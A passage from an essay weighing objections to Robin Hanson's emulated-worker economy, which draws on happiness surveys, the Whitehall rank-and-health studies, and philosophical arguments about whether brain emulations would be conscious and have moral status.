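Hanson argues from history that emulated lives would be worth living. Most people who ever lived were poor. Unless emulated workers would live much worse than those people did, he argues, anyone who thinks the workers' lives not worth living must say the same of the typical human life. He calls it "incredible cultural arrogance" to believe that only modern lives have been worth living.

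Researchers have surveyed people who live on very little today, though no such surveys exist for medieval peasants. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 rural sites around the world. Most of the sites had estimated incomes of less than $1,000 per person a year, and only 64 percent of households received any cash during the study. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated their satisfaction with their lives at 6.8 on average. Four sites averaged more than 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

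Smaller studies found something similar. *Happy just because* covers three Indigenous peoples, the Tsimane', Baka and Punan. In each group the most common description of life was "good", and no more than 4.2 percent of answers were "very bad". *Happy without money* compares very poor communities in two countries. The people who used money least were the most satisfied, with scores like those of rich countries.

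National polls report lower scores for the poor. Galbraith and colleagues note that no country producing less than $4,500 per person a year averaged more than 5.5 in the 2022 World Happiness Report, which uses the Gallup World Poll. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, which tends to produce lower answers than asking how satisfied they are, especially in poor countries. But the gap between the two questions has ranged from 0.3 points to one point, too small to explain averages above 8. In older Gallup figures from Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), people in poorer countries also tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. That is compatible with the other findings, because people can be unhappy with their income and still be satisfied with their lives.

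Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, came closer to asking what a poor life is worth. They asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries to imagine having a painless fatal disease. A drug would give them more years, but they would spend the rest of their lives in poverty. Someone who prefers twenty years in poverty to ten years as she lives now must think a poor year is worth more than half of a year at her present standard of living. By varying the numbers, they estimated how much of a year's value people thought poverty would destroy. Their middle estimate was three-quarters. If an ordinary life has a welfare of 60, that leaves a poor life at 15. The median answer across all countries was 95 percent, which would leave it at 3.

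These figures support Hanson less than they seem to, because the survey did not allow values below zero. Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is no worse than a year dead. When people said that life in poverty would not be worth living, and refused the drug every time, the researchers recorded them as valuing such a life at zero.

Most of the respondents were not poor, either, and were imagining a fall into poverty. People who have always lived on little, among neighbours who do the same, seem to think much better of their lives. This supports Hanson's suspicion that outsiders misjudge lives unlike their own. But the first emulated workers would be more like the respondents, because they would remember having weekends, children and a body before the scan, and would now earn only enough to pay for their own electricity.

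Satisfaction scores do not show the point below which a life is not worth living, since a person who answers 3 out of 10 may still be glad to have lived. Surveys of adults also omit everyone who died as a child, which was very common before modern medicine. And the things that make poor communities happy may be missing from emulated life. In the data of Galbraith and colleagues, household wealth alone explained about 5 percent of the variation in people's satisfaction, while wealth and village together explained 35 percent. The researchers suggest family, trust, social support and contact with nature as likely reasons for high satisfaction. An emulated worker could have close friends, perhaps including copies of herself, but a copy that lasts one afternoon has little chance to be part of a community like a village.

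Caplan thinks Hanson's comparison offers no comfort. On Econlib he asks how a middle-class American parent would feel on hearing that her child will earn only a subsistence wage, like almost every human before the last few centuries. He thinks the comparison would make her feel even worse. He is right about the parent, but she wants her child's life to go well, and she would not conclude that the child should never have been born. Hanson's comparison makes it likely that a life in ordinary poverty can be worth living, but it is no reason to be content with poverty that someone could relieve.

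### Copies that end with the task

Unlike the historical poor, some emulated workers would be temporary copies who expect to be deleted at the end of the workday. Hanson compares attitudes to such copies with attitudes to the transporter in *Star Trek*, which some people see as a horrible death and others see as like walking through a door. He predicts that those who think it "no big deal" will fill the emulations' world. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes this prediction and thinks the reverse would happen, because a ruthless employer would prefer workers who were terrified of deletion and would work as hard as they could to avoid it. Another Overcoming Bias reader replied to worries of this kind that threats do not get creative work out of people, so employers would choose minds that enjoy the job.

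Hanson's prediction seems more likely for short tasks with a fixed end. Fear gives a worker a reason to work hard only if hard work can save her, and in these tasks the operator will delete the copy whatever she does. But even a little fear could matter a great deal, because an hour of terror would take up the entire life of a copy that lasts an hour, while it is a small part of a life of eighty years.

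Even a calm copy might lose something by being deleted. If a copy is an episode in a longer life, as Hanson thinks, deleting her is like forgetting an evening, and the person loses only the memory. If she is a separate person, she loses all the years she could have had. Her employer can point out that she would never have existed without the task, and that an absorbing hour is better than nothing. This is the non-identity problem again, but the employer has a cheap alternative to deleting her once the task is over.

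Alexander shows how cheap retirement at a slow speed could be. If running an emulation at ordinary human speed costs $100 a year, running it at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which $10 in savings would earn at one percent interest. If copies are people, an employer who deletes one to save ten cents a year is open to a serious complaint. But this retirement is less generous than it sounds, because the worker would experience only one week in about nineteen years. If Hanson's era lasts two calendar years, she would experience less than eighteen hours of retirement by its end.

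Short-lived copies also make it harder to tell how well emulated lives are going. If a researcher asked the thousand copies who remember nothing but holidays to rate their lives, the scores might be excellent, even though they have spent every hour since they were copied working. Total welfare should include the holiday only once, because only the original took it. Average welfare depends on whether the original and her copies count as one person or a thousand and one, so anyone who objects to the scenario based on average welfare must settle that question first.

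### Selection for efficiency

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries about what long competition would do to emulated workers' ordinary human feelings. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks it unclear whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Employers would probably choose people who like work, and some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be gone. But happiness evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it might not help anyone earn a wage. If minds without enjoyment did the same work more cheaply, they would replace the others. In Bostrom's extreme case, an advanced civilisation benefits nobody because its minds have no valuable experiences, or perhaps no experiences at all.

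Hanson expects engineers to find small adjustments to emulated minds, including ones that suppress sexual desire. Alexander suggests they might also use stimulants that act on a single region of the brain, so that a worker's attention never wanders from her task, and that employers might control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward. Each adjustment might look like a minor gain in productivity, but together they could leave a worker unable to want anything except her job.

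How soon this could happen depends on how well engineers understand the brain. When a reader on Econlib suggested removing emulations' self-awareness and keeping their intellect, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this and leave the rest working. If enjoyment is just as hard to separate from skill and curiosity, early employers could not remove it without damaging the worker. That protection would weaken as engineers learned more, and emulated researchers working at a thousand times human speed might learn a great deal in a calendar year.

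Such workers might still say that they wanted to go on living. Hanson advises critics to look at the new era from its residents' point of view and find out what they enjoy and take pride in. This is good advice about strangers, but a wish to go on living is weak evidence of a good life. A commenter on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog wrote that he would be happy to go on living to care for an infirm relative, even in a life he would not choose for its own sake. People also stay alive out of duty, hope or fear of dying.

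Copying gives a further reason to doubt that emulated workers who want to live have good lives. Minds that wanted to continue and to make copies of themselves would become more numerous whether or not they enjoyed anything, so after enough copying nearly every worker would want to live. Their desire to live would be evidence of what employers had selected for. An investigator trying to learn whether the workers' lives were good would need to know whether they felt pleasure or distress during the working day, and whether they would still choose the job after a long rest with their minds unadjusted.

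Some critics might object even if the workers were happy. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds, which consider only welfare, if people selected for the purpose are really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he replies that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment, and that people value more than security. A cheerful worker without love, freedom or time to think may have much lower welfare than her mood suggests if those things are part of what makes a life go well, but her cheerfulness is nearly all that counts if welfare is only a matter of how life feels.

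## Whether the two objections are the same

The two objections are different, though they are easy to treat as one complaint about a world full of emulated workers because Robin Hanson heard both at the same talks. Each can be true of a society where the other is false. The table below describes four such societies and includes the subordination objection, which can apply even where neither of the others does.

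| Society | Rank objection | Welfare objection | Subordination objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations flourish and outrank biological humans | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Emulations suffer unseen beneath biological humans | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Emulations suffer yet outrank biological humans | Applies | Applies | Depends on their rights |
| Emulations are content but have inferior standing | Does not apply | Depends on what welfare is | Applies |

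Emulated architects could have long holidays, close friends and work they love. They could also design every building that anyone admires, and clients could stop hiring biological architects. The biological architects would then have lost status, but nobody could object that the emulations live badly or are oppressed.

In a hypothetical case, a firm runs thousands of emulated clerks to check old records, a job that no biological human ever had. The clerks are exhausted and terrified of deletion, and the public assumes that ordinary software does the checking. The clerks' lives are awful, but no biological human loses any esteem to them.

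Suppose an emulated surgeon is the most famous doctor in the world but spends eighteen hours a day operating in a state of dread. Both objections apply to her society, one because she suffers and the other because she has eclipsed the biological surgeons. A month's rest would help her but not them. Whether she is also a subordinate depends on whether she can refuse to operate. She could still be one despite her fame, since Roman crowds adored gladiators who were slaves.

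The final case is a hypothetical country where emulated gardeners enjoy their work and want no other, but the law does not let them quit, vote or own anything. They are cheerful and outrank nobody, so only the subordination objection clearly applies.

Hanson's scenario could include people like all of these. Its fast, admired managers may resemble the architects, and a copy that lives for one afternoon may be closer to the clerks. A critic can therefore make both objections to the scenario without confusing them.

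### What would satisfy the critic

Suppose a law doubles emulated workers' pay and gives them every second day off. This should please a critic worried about their quality of life, but a critic worried about the rank of biological humans has no reason to be pleased and may have more to complain about. An emulated engineer on a subsistence wage spends nearly all her time at work, where few biological humans see her. With money and free days, she could write novels, enter chess tournaments and stand for office, and she might beat her biological rivals at all of these. If employers pay for the changes out of profits, biological shareholders also lose some of the wealth that still gives them rank.

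The law might instead help biological humans a little. An emulation with free time could keep in touch with her biological cousins, who might take pride in her success. Shorter hours could also slow the growth of the emulations' economy and give everyone else longer to adjust. But these benefits would be side effects of the law.

Remedies for the rank objection would do little for the workers. A government could bar emulations from public contests, or make firms hide the names and faces of their emulated staff. Biological humans would feel less outshone, but the workers would get no more rest, and mistreatment would be harder to discover. Taken far enough, this policy could lead to a society like that of the unseen clerks.

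Refusing to create any emulations would answer both objections, which helps explain why people confuse them. Two critics could support a ban for different reasons, one to protect biological humans and the other to protect the emulated workers. If the ban failed, they might well disagree about the workers' pay.

### If rank matters only because low rank hurts

Someone who thinks there is only one objection could reply that rank matters only because low rank makes people unhappy. Hanson seems to assume this when he writes of the "pain of low social status" in the passage on shared poverty that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016). If low rank is bad only because it is painful, then both objections are about welfare.

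They would still be about different people's welfare, and the two groups' interests can conflict. In the earlier example, ten billion biological humans each have a welfare of 60 and a trillion emulations each have a welfare of 5. If being outshone lowers each biological human's welfare by six points, the total loss is 60 billion. A reform that raises each emulation's welfare from 5 to 5.1 adds 100 billion. Anyone who counts everybody's welfare equally should therefore support the reform, even if it causes that entire loss. So the rank objection is easy to outweigh when it is treated as a claim about welfare, unless the welfare of emulations counts for less.

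Whether a loss of rank lowers anyone's welfare also depends on what welfare is. *Hedonists* think a life goes well or badly only because of how pleasant or unpleasant its experiences are. According to *desire theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On *objective-list theories*, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

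A biological surgeon might retire to a remote island as the most admired doctor in her city and never hear that emulated surgeons have since taken her place in everyone's esteem. A hedonist would say she has lost nothing, because her experiences are the same as they would have been otherwise. Many desire theories imply that her life has gone worse if she wanted the city to keep thinking of her as its best surgeon, but not if she never cared what it thought. On an objective-list theory, she keeps her achievements, because the patients she saved are unaffected, but she has lost something if the list includes the respect of others.

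The theories also differ on humanity's loss of its central role. A hedonist counts this loss only to the extent that people feel bad about it. A desire theorist has to decide which desires count. A man may want a rare frog on another continent to survive, but it would be strange to say that his own life goes worse if the frog dies out without his knowing. So some versions of the theory count only desires about the person's own life. A wish for humanity to stay in charge after one's death seems closer to the wish about the frog, so these versions would exclude much of what Hanson's listeners complained about.

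The same differences determine whether the welfare objection applies to the contented gardeners. It does not apply under hedonism or a simple desire theory, even if engineers gave the gardeners their desires. A more demanding desire theory might count only desires that the gardeners would keep if they understood where these came from. If freedom is on the objective list, their lives lack something important. The exhausted clerks live badly according to all three theories, because they are in distress, want it to stop, and have no time for friends or learning.

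A critic could also say that it would be bad for humanity to lose its place even if no biological human's life went worse. The rank objection would then not be about welfare, and would have even less to do with concern for the workers.

### Rank and health in the British civil service

If low rank shortens lives or makes them miserable, the rank objection is much more serious than a complaint about wounded pride. The best-known evidence comes from the two Whitehall studies of civil servants in London. Brunner (2007), in *Biology and Health Inequality*, describes the first, which examined 17,530 men in the late 1960s. Over the following years, men in clerical grades were 2.2 times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as senior administrators, and men in the grades between them were 1.6 times as likely.

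Poverty probably doesn't explain this pattern. All these men had stable office jobs and free health care, and even the comfortable middle grades did worse than the top one. Smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure together explained only a third of the difference.

The second study, Whitehall II, enrolled 10,308 men and women from 1985. In *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality*, Stringhini, Dugravot and colleagues (2011) followed them for an average of nearly twenty years and found that the death rate in the lowest grades was 1.62 times that in the highest. Differences in smoking, drinking, diet and exercise explained about 75 percent of the gap, though this estimate is very imprecise. Among employees of the French national gas and electricity company, the death rate in the lowest ranks was 1.94 times that in the highest, and the same habits explained only 19 percent of the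 gap. Unhealthy habits were more evenly spread across the ranks in the French company, yet people at the bottom still died earlier. The Whitehall differences also lasted into old age. *Midlife contributors to socioeconomic differences in frailty during later life* reports that, at an average age of 69, civil servants with high status were frail in 2 percent of assessments and those with low status in 7 percent.

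Brunner suspects that chronic stress from having little control over one's work is part of the explanation. Among men in Whitehall II, the grades differed in a cluster of warning signs that includes abdominal fat and high blood pressure. Job control, habits and a measure of how the nervous system regulates the heart together accounted for the whole difference. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they could not tell which came first.

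Anne Case and Christina Paxson think the causation mostly runs the other way. *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance* (2010) follows the same people over time, using the Whitehall II data. A change in someone's grade did not predict a later change in their self-rated health, but people who reported good health were more likely to be promoted later. Once the analysis included the grade people would reach in the *next* phase of the study, their current grade no longer predicted their current health. A future promotion can hardly cause good health today, so healthy people are probably more likely to be promoted. Taller people and those who had not spent long periods in hospital as children also started in higher grades. Case and Paxson acknowledge that this part of their analysis relies on a single measure, self-rated health.

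Studies of promotion outside the civil service mostly agree with them. *Do People Become Healthier after Being Promoted?* (Boyce and Oswald, 2008) examined about a thousand promotions among British workers. The people promoted tended to be healthier beforehand, and their general health did not improve afterwards. New managers did visit their doctors about 10 percent less often, but perhaps only because they were busier. The 2012 version of the paper reported significantly worse psychological health after promotion. In *Association of managerial position with cardiovascular risk factors*, managers at a Japanese company had lower blood pressure and cholesterol than other staff. But when the researchers compared the same employees before and after they became managers, the blood pressure advantage disappeared and cholesterol was slightly higher.

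However, promotion is an imperfect test of rank because it usually brings longer hours and more responsibility. A prize raises someone's rank without adding management duties. Boyce and Oswald cite a finding that Nobel Prize winners live one to two years longer than people who were only nominated. This suggests that rank itself helps, provided that luck decides which nominees win.

Scientists can assign monkeys to social ranks for years at a time, which they can't do with people. In *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026) put 47 female rhesus macaques into new groups one at a time, because early arrivals usually come to dominate later ones. They then gave all the monkeys a flu vaccine. The top quarter in rank had an antibody response about 1.5 times as strong as the bottom quarter's. A second antibody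 measure showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, weight and other factors. A year later, the researchers reshuffled the ranks and gave a booster. A monkey's rank at the first vaccination still predicted her response, but her new rank did not clearly predict it.

In these monkeys, rank seems to affect the body. But low-ranking females also suffered more aggression and took part in less grooming, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from that of bad treatment. Brunner describes a review of seven primate species which suggests that treatment matters a great deal. Subordinate animals had relatively high levels of the stress hormone cortisol when others harassed them more and when they had less support from companions and kin.

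This makes the health evidence less alarming for biological humans than it first appears. A clerk in Whitehall takes orders all day, whereas a wealthy biological retiree would take orders from nobody and could spend his time with friends, even if emulations were better than he was at everything. But an emulated worker would have a manager, little control over her hours and perhaps a class of faster emulations above her. If low rank does harm people, it may mainly harm the emulated workers, as part of what makes their lives bad.

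### Income rank and happiness

Evidence about happiness supports the idea that rank matters more strongly. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, analysed surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries to find out whether people's well-being depends on how much they earn, how far others out-earn them, or simply how many others do. Suppose someone who earns $20,000 compares herself with two neighbours who earn $30,000 and $40,000. If only her rank matters, her well-being won't change when the neighbours' incomes rise to $40,000 and $50,000, because the same two people still out-earn her.

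In 80 percent of the countries, rank predicted well-being better than the other two measures. People at the top of the national income distribution rated their lives almost one point higher, on a scale up to ten, than similar people at the bottom, even with absolute income held constant. This doesn't establish that rank causes happiness. The result also depends on how researchers measure income, because the link with rank was no longer significant when they adjusted for household size. In *Income Status and Life Satisfaction*, FitzRoy and Nolan (2021) found in two decades of British data that rank usually mattered, but so did household income and the incomes of comparable people.

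Stronger evidence of causation comes from Norway, where everyone's tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so people could see exactly where they stood. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* finds that this increased the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. An earlier version of the paper attributes some of this, though probably not all, to changes in how people saw their relative income. The percentages do not show how much of the change came from poorer people becoming less happy and how much from richer people becoming happier. But they suggest that biological humans would suffer more from emulations' superiority if they were constantly reminded of it.

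Income rank supports the rank objection less directly than one might expect. In Hanson's scenario, most emulated workers are poor and many biological humans are rich. If a woman has the median income among ten billion biological humans, and a trillion emulations arrive who all earn less than she does, she will earn more than about 99.5 percent of everyone. She should feel much better off if she compares her income with theirs. Hanson's listeners were presumably thinking of ability and influence rather than income, and the income studies do not measure those.

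Counting lost rank as lost welfare also raises an arithmetical problem. When one person moves up a ranking, someone else moves down, and the average position is always the middle. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that well-being rises in roughly a straight line with income rank. If the same were true of ranks between biological humans and emulations, the well-being biological humans lost with each place would be matched by an equal gain for the emulations who passed them. Total welfare would fall only if losing a place hurts more than gaining one helps, if emulations do not enjoy high rank, or if their enjoyment counts for less.

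The effect of rank also varies between countries. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80 percent weaker in countries where people were most involved in civic life, and more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least. If features of the societies themselves cause these differences, biological humans might reduce the pain of losing rank without changing anything about the emulations.

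### Whether concern for the workers hides concern for rank

Hanson's remark that he mostly hears about lost status could mean only that more of his listeners talk about status than about the workers' lives. It is little evidence that people who talk about the workers' lives are really worried about their own status. If most listeners complained openly about status, they did not need a more respectable excuse, and their complaints do not show the motives of the minority who gave a different reason.

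A better argument for a hidden motive starts from the fact that Hanson's listeners prefer other AI to emulations. If biological humans would be about equally rich and equally insecure with either, as Hanson argues, something else must explain that preference. One difference is that emulations would be rivals who resemble people, and the experiments on replacement by robots suggest that losing to such a rival hurts more.

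But the scenarios also differ in who does the work. Someone who believes that emulations are people could prefer other AI because software without feelings cannot be exploited. A reader who commented on Caplan's criticism of Hanson on Econlib (2016) argued that once machines had no trace of humanity or consciousness, people could "feel free to let these things multiply at their service", as they do with elevators, without cruelty. He also feared that machines with goals of their own would wipe out humanity. Neither his concern about cruelty nor his fear of extinction requires any interest in rank.

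This explanation works only if people believe that emulations would have feelings. Hanson thinks people would come to believe something close to this. On Econlib (2017) he wrote that emulations, being more articulate and expressive than most humans, could quickly persuade most people that they act very much like creatures with pain, pleasure and desires. He gave the example of the robot characters in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*, whom audiences readily credit with such capacities. But people at a talk have never met an emulation, and some may have regarded emulations as mere programs, in which case a worry about exploitation could not explain their preference. The explanation also depends on the other AI having no feelings, because choosing an AI that could suffer as much as an emulation would not prevent any suffering.

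A researcher could separate these explanations by asking people which technology they would rather see first, then changing one detail at a time. If the emulated workers had good pay, short hours and happy lives, people worried about exploitation should become less opposed to emulations, while people worried about rank should stay opposed or become more so. If the emulations' conditions were as bad as before but the other AI suffered just as much, and was still too alien for people to compare themselves with it, only the people worried about rank should still have a reason to prefer the other AI. If the emulations instead worked out of sight and never competed with biological humans, only the people worried about rank should become less opposed.

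The experiment would need at least one more variation. Someone who thinks that even happy emulated workers would be subordinates might remain opposed after hearing about their pay and holidays, and could be mistaken for someone worried about rank. Adding that the emulations can quit, vote and own property should reassure the first person but not the second. Many people would probably have several worries at once. Participants might also not believe the description, since it is hard to imagine being happy as a copy on somebody's server. If emulations ever existed, it would be more revealing to see who voted to raise their pay when the raise would also help the emulations gain higher status than everyone else.

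Even if the experiment showed that nearly everyone who talks about emulated workers' lives is worried about rank, this would not refute the welfare objection. If a taxi company reports that a rival's cars have faulty brakes, it obviously wants the rival's customers, but someone would still have to test the brakes to find out whether they work. Likewise, whether emulated workers would be exhausted, frightened or deleted after an hour depends on how employers would treat them, not on why someone raises the question.

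Motives matter when we have to take someone's word, or when they may have left out evidence against their view. They also help predict what people will do. Critics who care only about rank may lose interest in the workers as soon as biological humans feel secure, so the workers could not rely on them as allies. But suspicion about motives applies to both sides of the debate, because anyone who owns the hardware that emulated workers run on has a strong financial reason to believe the workers are happy.

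## Whether emulated humans have the same moral status as biological humans

Weighing emulated workers' gains against biological humans' loss of rank assumes that the same amount of welfare matters equally in emulations and biological humans. A critic can reject this assumption by arguing that emulations would feel nothing, and so have no welfare to count, or that their feelings would matter less.

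### The material a mind runs on

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two capacities that people often take to be the basis of moral status. A mouse is *sentient*, meaning it can have experiences such as pain, and on a common view this gives it some moral status. A human adult is also *sapient*, meaning she is self-aware and can respond to reasons, and this gives her full moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that an artificial mind with both capacities would have full moral status too.

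They then propose a principle of *substrate non-discrimination* (a substrate is the material a mind runs on). Under this principle, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether their minds run on neurons or silicon. They argue that rejecting it would be like racism, because a mind's material has no more moral importance in itself than skin colour.

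A companion principle holds that how a being came to exist does not affect its moral status. A child conceived through in vitro fertilization matters as much as any other, and most opponents of human cloning accept that a cloned baby would too. By the same reasoning, an emulation should not have a lower moral status because she began as a scan.

Both principles apply only to beings with the same experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that the first does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Someone who thinks emulations feel nothing can therefore accept both principles and still deny that emulations have moral status.

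In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to treat them differently. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a mind's hardware matters only through its effects on these.

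They also think people would probably owe more to artificial minds of human ability than to human strangers. This could be true even if the minds had no higher status. Parents have duties to their own child that they do not have to an identical child next door, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the makers or owners of a mind may have similar special duties to it. A firm that copies an engineer a million times might owe each copy more than it owes a stranger who applies for a job.

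### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an emulation would feel what the original person felt comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers claims that any two systems with the same *functional organisation*, at a level of detail fine enough to determine how they behave, have exactly the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how these states and the system's inputs determine what happens next.

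If this is false, there could be a silicon duplicate of a conscious man, which Chalmers calls Robot, that has the same organisation but feels nothing. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of the man's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of his brain works as before, and his behaviour doesn't change. She then replaces a neighbouring neuron and lets the two chips communicate directly. She continues until no neurons are left and the man has become Robot.

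The man is at a basketball game, where he sees bright uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. He experiences all of this at the start of the surgery and none of it at the end. So either his experience vanishes all at once when the surgeon replaces some particular neuron, or it fades gradually. Chalmers finds the sudden loss very hard to believe, because the surgeon could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that one neuron in and out, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

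If experience fades, there must be someone halfway between the original man and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees pale pink where the original man saw bright red, and feels a twinge where the original had a headache. But his brain's organisation has not changed, so he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is also implausible. He concludes that experience would not fade, and so Robot is conscious.

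An emulation differs from Robot in that one processor does the work of many neurons. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which tiny people do the neurons' jobs, then some of them take over the work of others and keep written records of each neuron's state, until a single person does everything. He argues that the same reasoning applies if the causal organisation survives each takeover.

A second thought experiment concerns the kind of experience a duplicate would have. The surgeon installs a silicon backup for up to a tenth of the man's brain, with a switch between the backup and the neurons. If silicon produced blue where neurons produced red, each flip of the switch would change the colour he saw when looking at an apple, but he would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake. If he is right, an emulation who sincerely reports enjoying her work has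 the same pleasant feelings as a biological human in the same state of mind.

### Where critics stop the argument

The surgeon may be unable to replace even the first neuron with a chip that does the same job. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the hypothesis that only neurons and similar cells could have a brain's fine-grained organisation. Chalmers answers this sort of worry by saying that his principle concerns only systems that share that organisation, so it would hold even if no machine could. This reply defends the principle without showing that it applies to emulations. Engineers would have to decide how much of each cell's chemistry to model, and the argument would not cover an emulation who lacked something important. It also might not cover a worker whose mind engineers had adjusted for productivity, since she would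 no longer match any biological brain.

Other critics accept a sudden loss of experience. Mogensen compares experience to a pencilled sentence about someone's bright yellow socks. If a writer keeps copying the sentence, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay bright yellow. Eventually a slightly lighter stroke leaves no sentence. A man's experience might likewise stay vivid while the brain activity that carries it degrades, until one more chip leaves nothing to carry it. This sudden loss would be no more mysterious than the loss of the sentence.

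Joe's mistake has drawn several replies. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind, tries to say so, and hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head could be thinking this, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if he were enjoying the game. A new thought such as "I'm going blind" would therefore correspond to no change in how his brain works. This is a good objection unless thoughts can change without any change in the brain.

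Mogensen reports an objection from Ned Block that is harder to answer. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working perfectly because its organisation is the same as before. Block replies that this begs the question, because if Joe is wrong about his own experience, his introspection has failed, whatever its organisation. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that they are not fully rational, whereas Joe is. But nobody has observed a rational person with half a silicon brain, so confidence about Joe rests on ordinary cases that may be a poor guide to his. *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) argues similarly about the switch that, if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way, it is not absurd that introspection would miss a real change.

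Mogensen's main proposal avoids both sudden loss and fading. Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it bit by bit with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze statue, though there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. If consciousness is a pattern of *brain* activity, it could similarly become unclear whether a half-silicon system has the pattern. There would be no definite fact about whether Joe had the original vivid experience or none, but he would not have a pale, muffled one. So no one who was definitely conscious would be wrong about their own experiences.

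This proposal requires consciousness to have borderline cases, and Chalmers and many other philosophers doubt that it does. It also requires that no part of a brain's activity has experiences on its own. Otherwise the surgeon could replace all the visual neurons first, leaving a man who heard the crowd and saw nothing, yet believed that he saw everything. That would bring back Joe's mistake about his own experience.

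So the argument does not prove that an emulation would be conscious. But Mogensen is only trying to block it, and does not claim to have shown that silicon duplicates would feel nothing. It is much harder to find a reason to think that neurons are special than to show that they might be.

### Views on which an emulation feels nothing

Searle's *biological naturalism* holds that consciousness is a biological process, like digestion, and that the physical workings of the brain cause it. Samuel Iglesias applies this view to moral status in an essay for the 2023 National Oxford Uehiro Prize. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and anything that can follow the rules can run it, even water pipes or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of stones. The pipes could answer an insult with a hurt reply. Iglesias concludes that computers running programs only simulate consciousness, and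 so have no moral status.

He accepts that an inorganic brain could be conscious if it reproduced the physical causes of consciousness, just as an artificial heart can pump without living tissue. Nobody knows what those causes are. Special hardware might reproduce them if they are patterns of electrical activity, but probably could not if they include the chemistry that keeps cells alive.

Iglesias goes too far, at least for emulations, when he says that there is no more reason to think a digital computer is conscious than to think a chair is. He cites LaMDA, a Google chatbot that told an engineer it was afraid of being turned off. A chatbot can learn such sentences from human writing. An emulation would say the same thing because a model of a woman's brain had gone through the steps that once made her afraid. That is some evidence of fear, though the steps might not be enough to produce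 it. He also warns that crediting programs with feelings would expose people to manipulation and make realistic simulations of society immoral to run, but these consequences are not evidence that programs cannot feel.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a more cautious biological view, on which consciousness may depend on being alive. He thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of a living body, and feelings grow out of this regulation. Brains also do not divide neatly into hardware and software, because what a neuron does depends on what it is made of, so there may be no separate program to copy. Simulating a metabolism does not keep anything alive, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Defenders of emulations can answer that a simulated calculator really does add. Much of the dispute is about whether feeling is more like addition, which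 a simulation can carry out, or more like wetness, which it can only represent.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* gives a more exact reason to doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious. It identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately, and measures this integration with a quantity called phi. Neurons in parts of the human brain affect one another in dense loops, which gives a high phi. In a conventional processor, each transistor responds to only a few others, and the wiring is the same whether the machine is running an emulated person or a spreadsheet. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain.

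Because phi depends on hardware, the same emulation might be conscious on chips whose physical circuits were wired like a brain. Under the theory, Robot could therefore be conscious even if an emulated accountant is not. In Chalmers's story, experience would survive while separate chips replaced the neurons, then disappear as one processor took over the work of many chips. The accountant's reports would not change as this happened, so someone like Joe would appear at this stage instead of during the neuron replacement. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that some simple arrangements of logic gates that do nothing intelligent would have a higher phi than a human brain. Tononi accepted this, but many others take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

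Bryan Caplan, the economist who argued with Hanson about idle owners, also thinks that emulations would feel nothing. If he is right, employers could not make their emulated workers miserable, so the welfare objection would not apply, but the rank objection still would, because software without feelings could still surpass biological humans.

### Bodies and species

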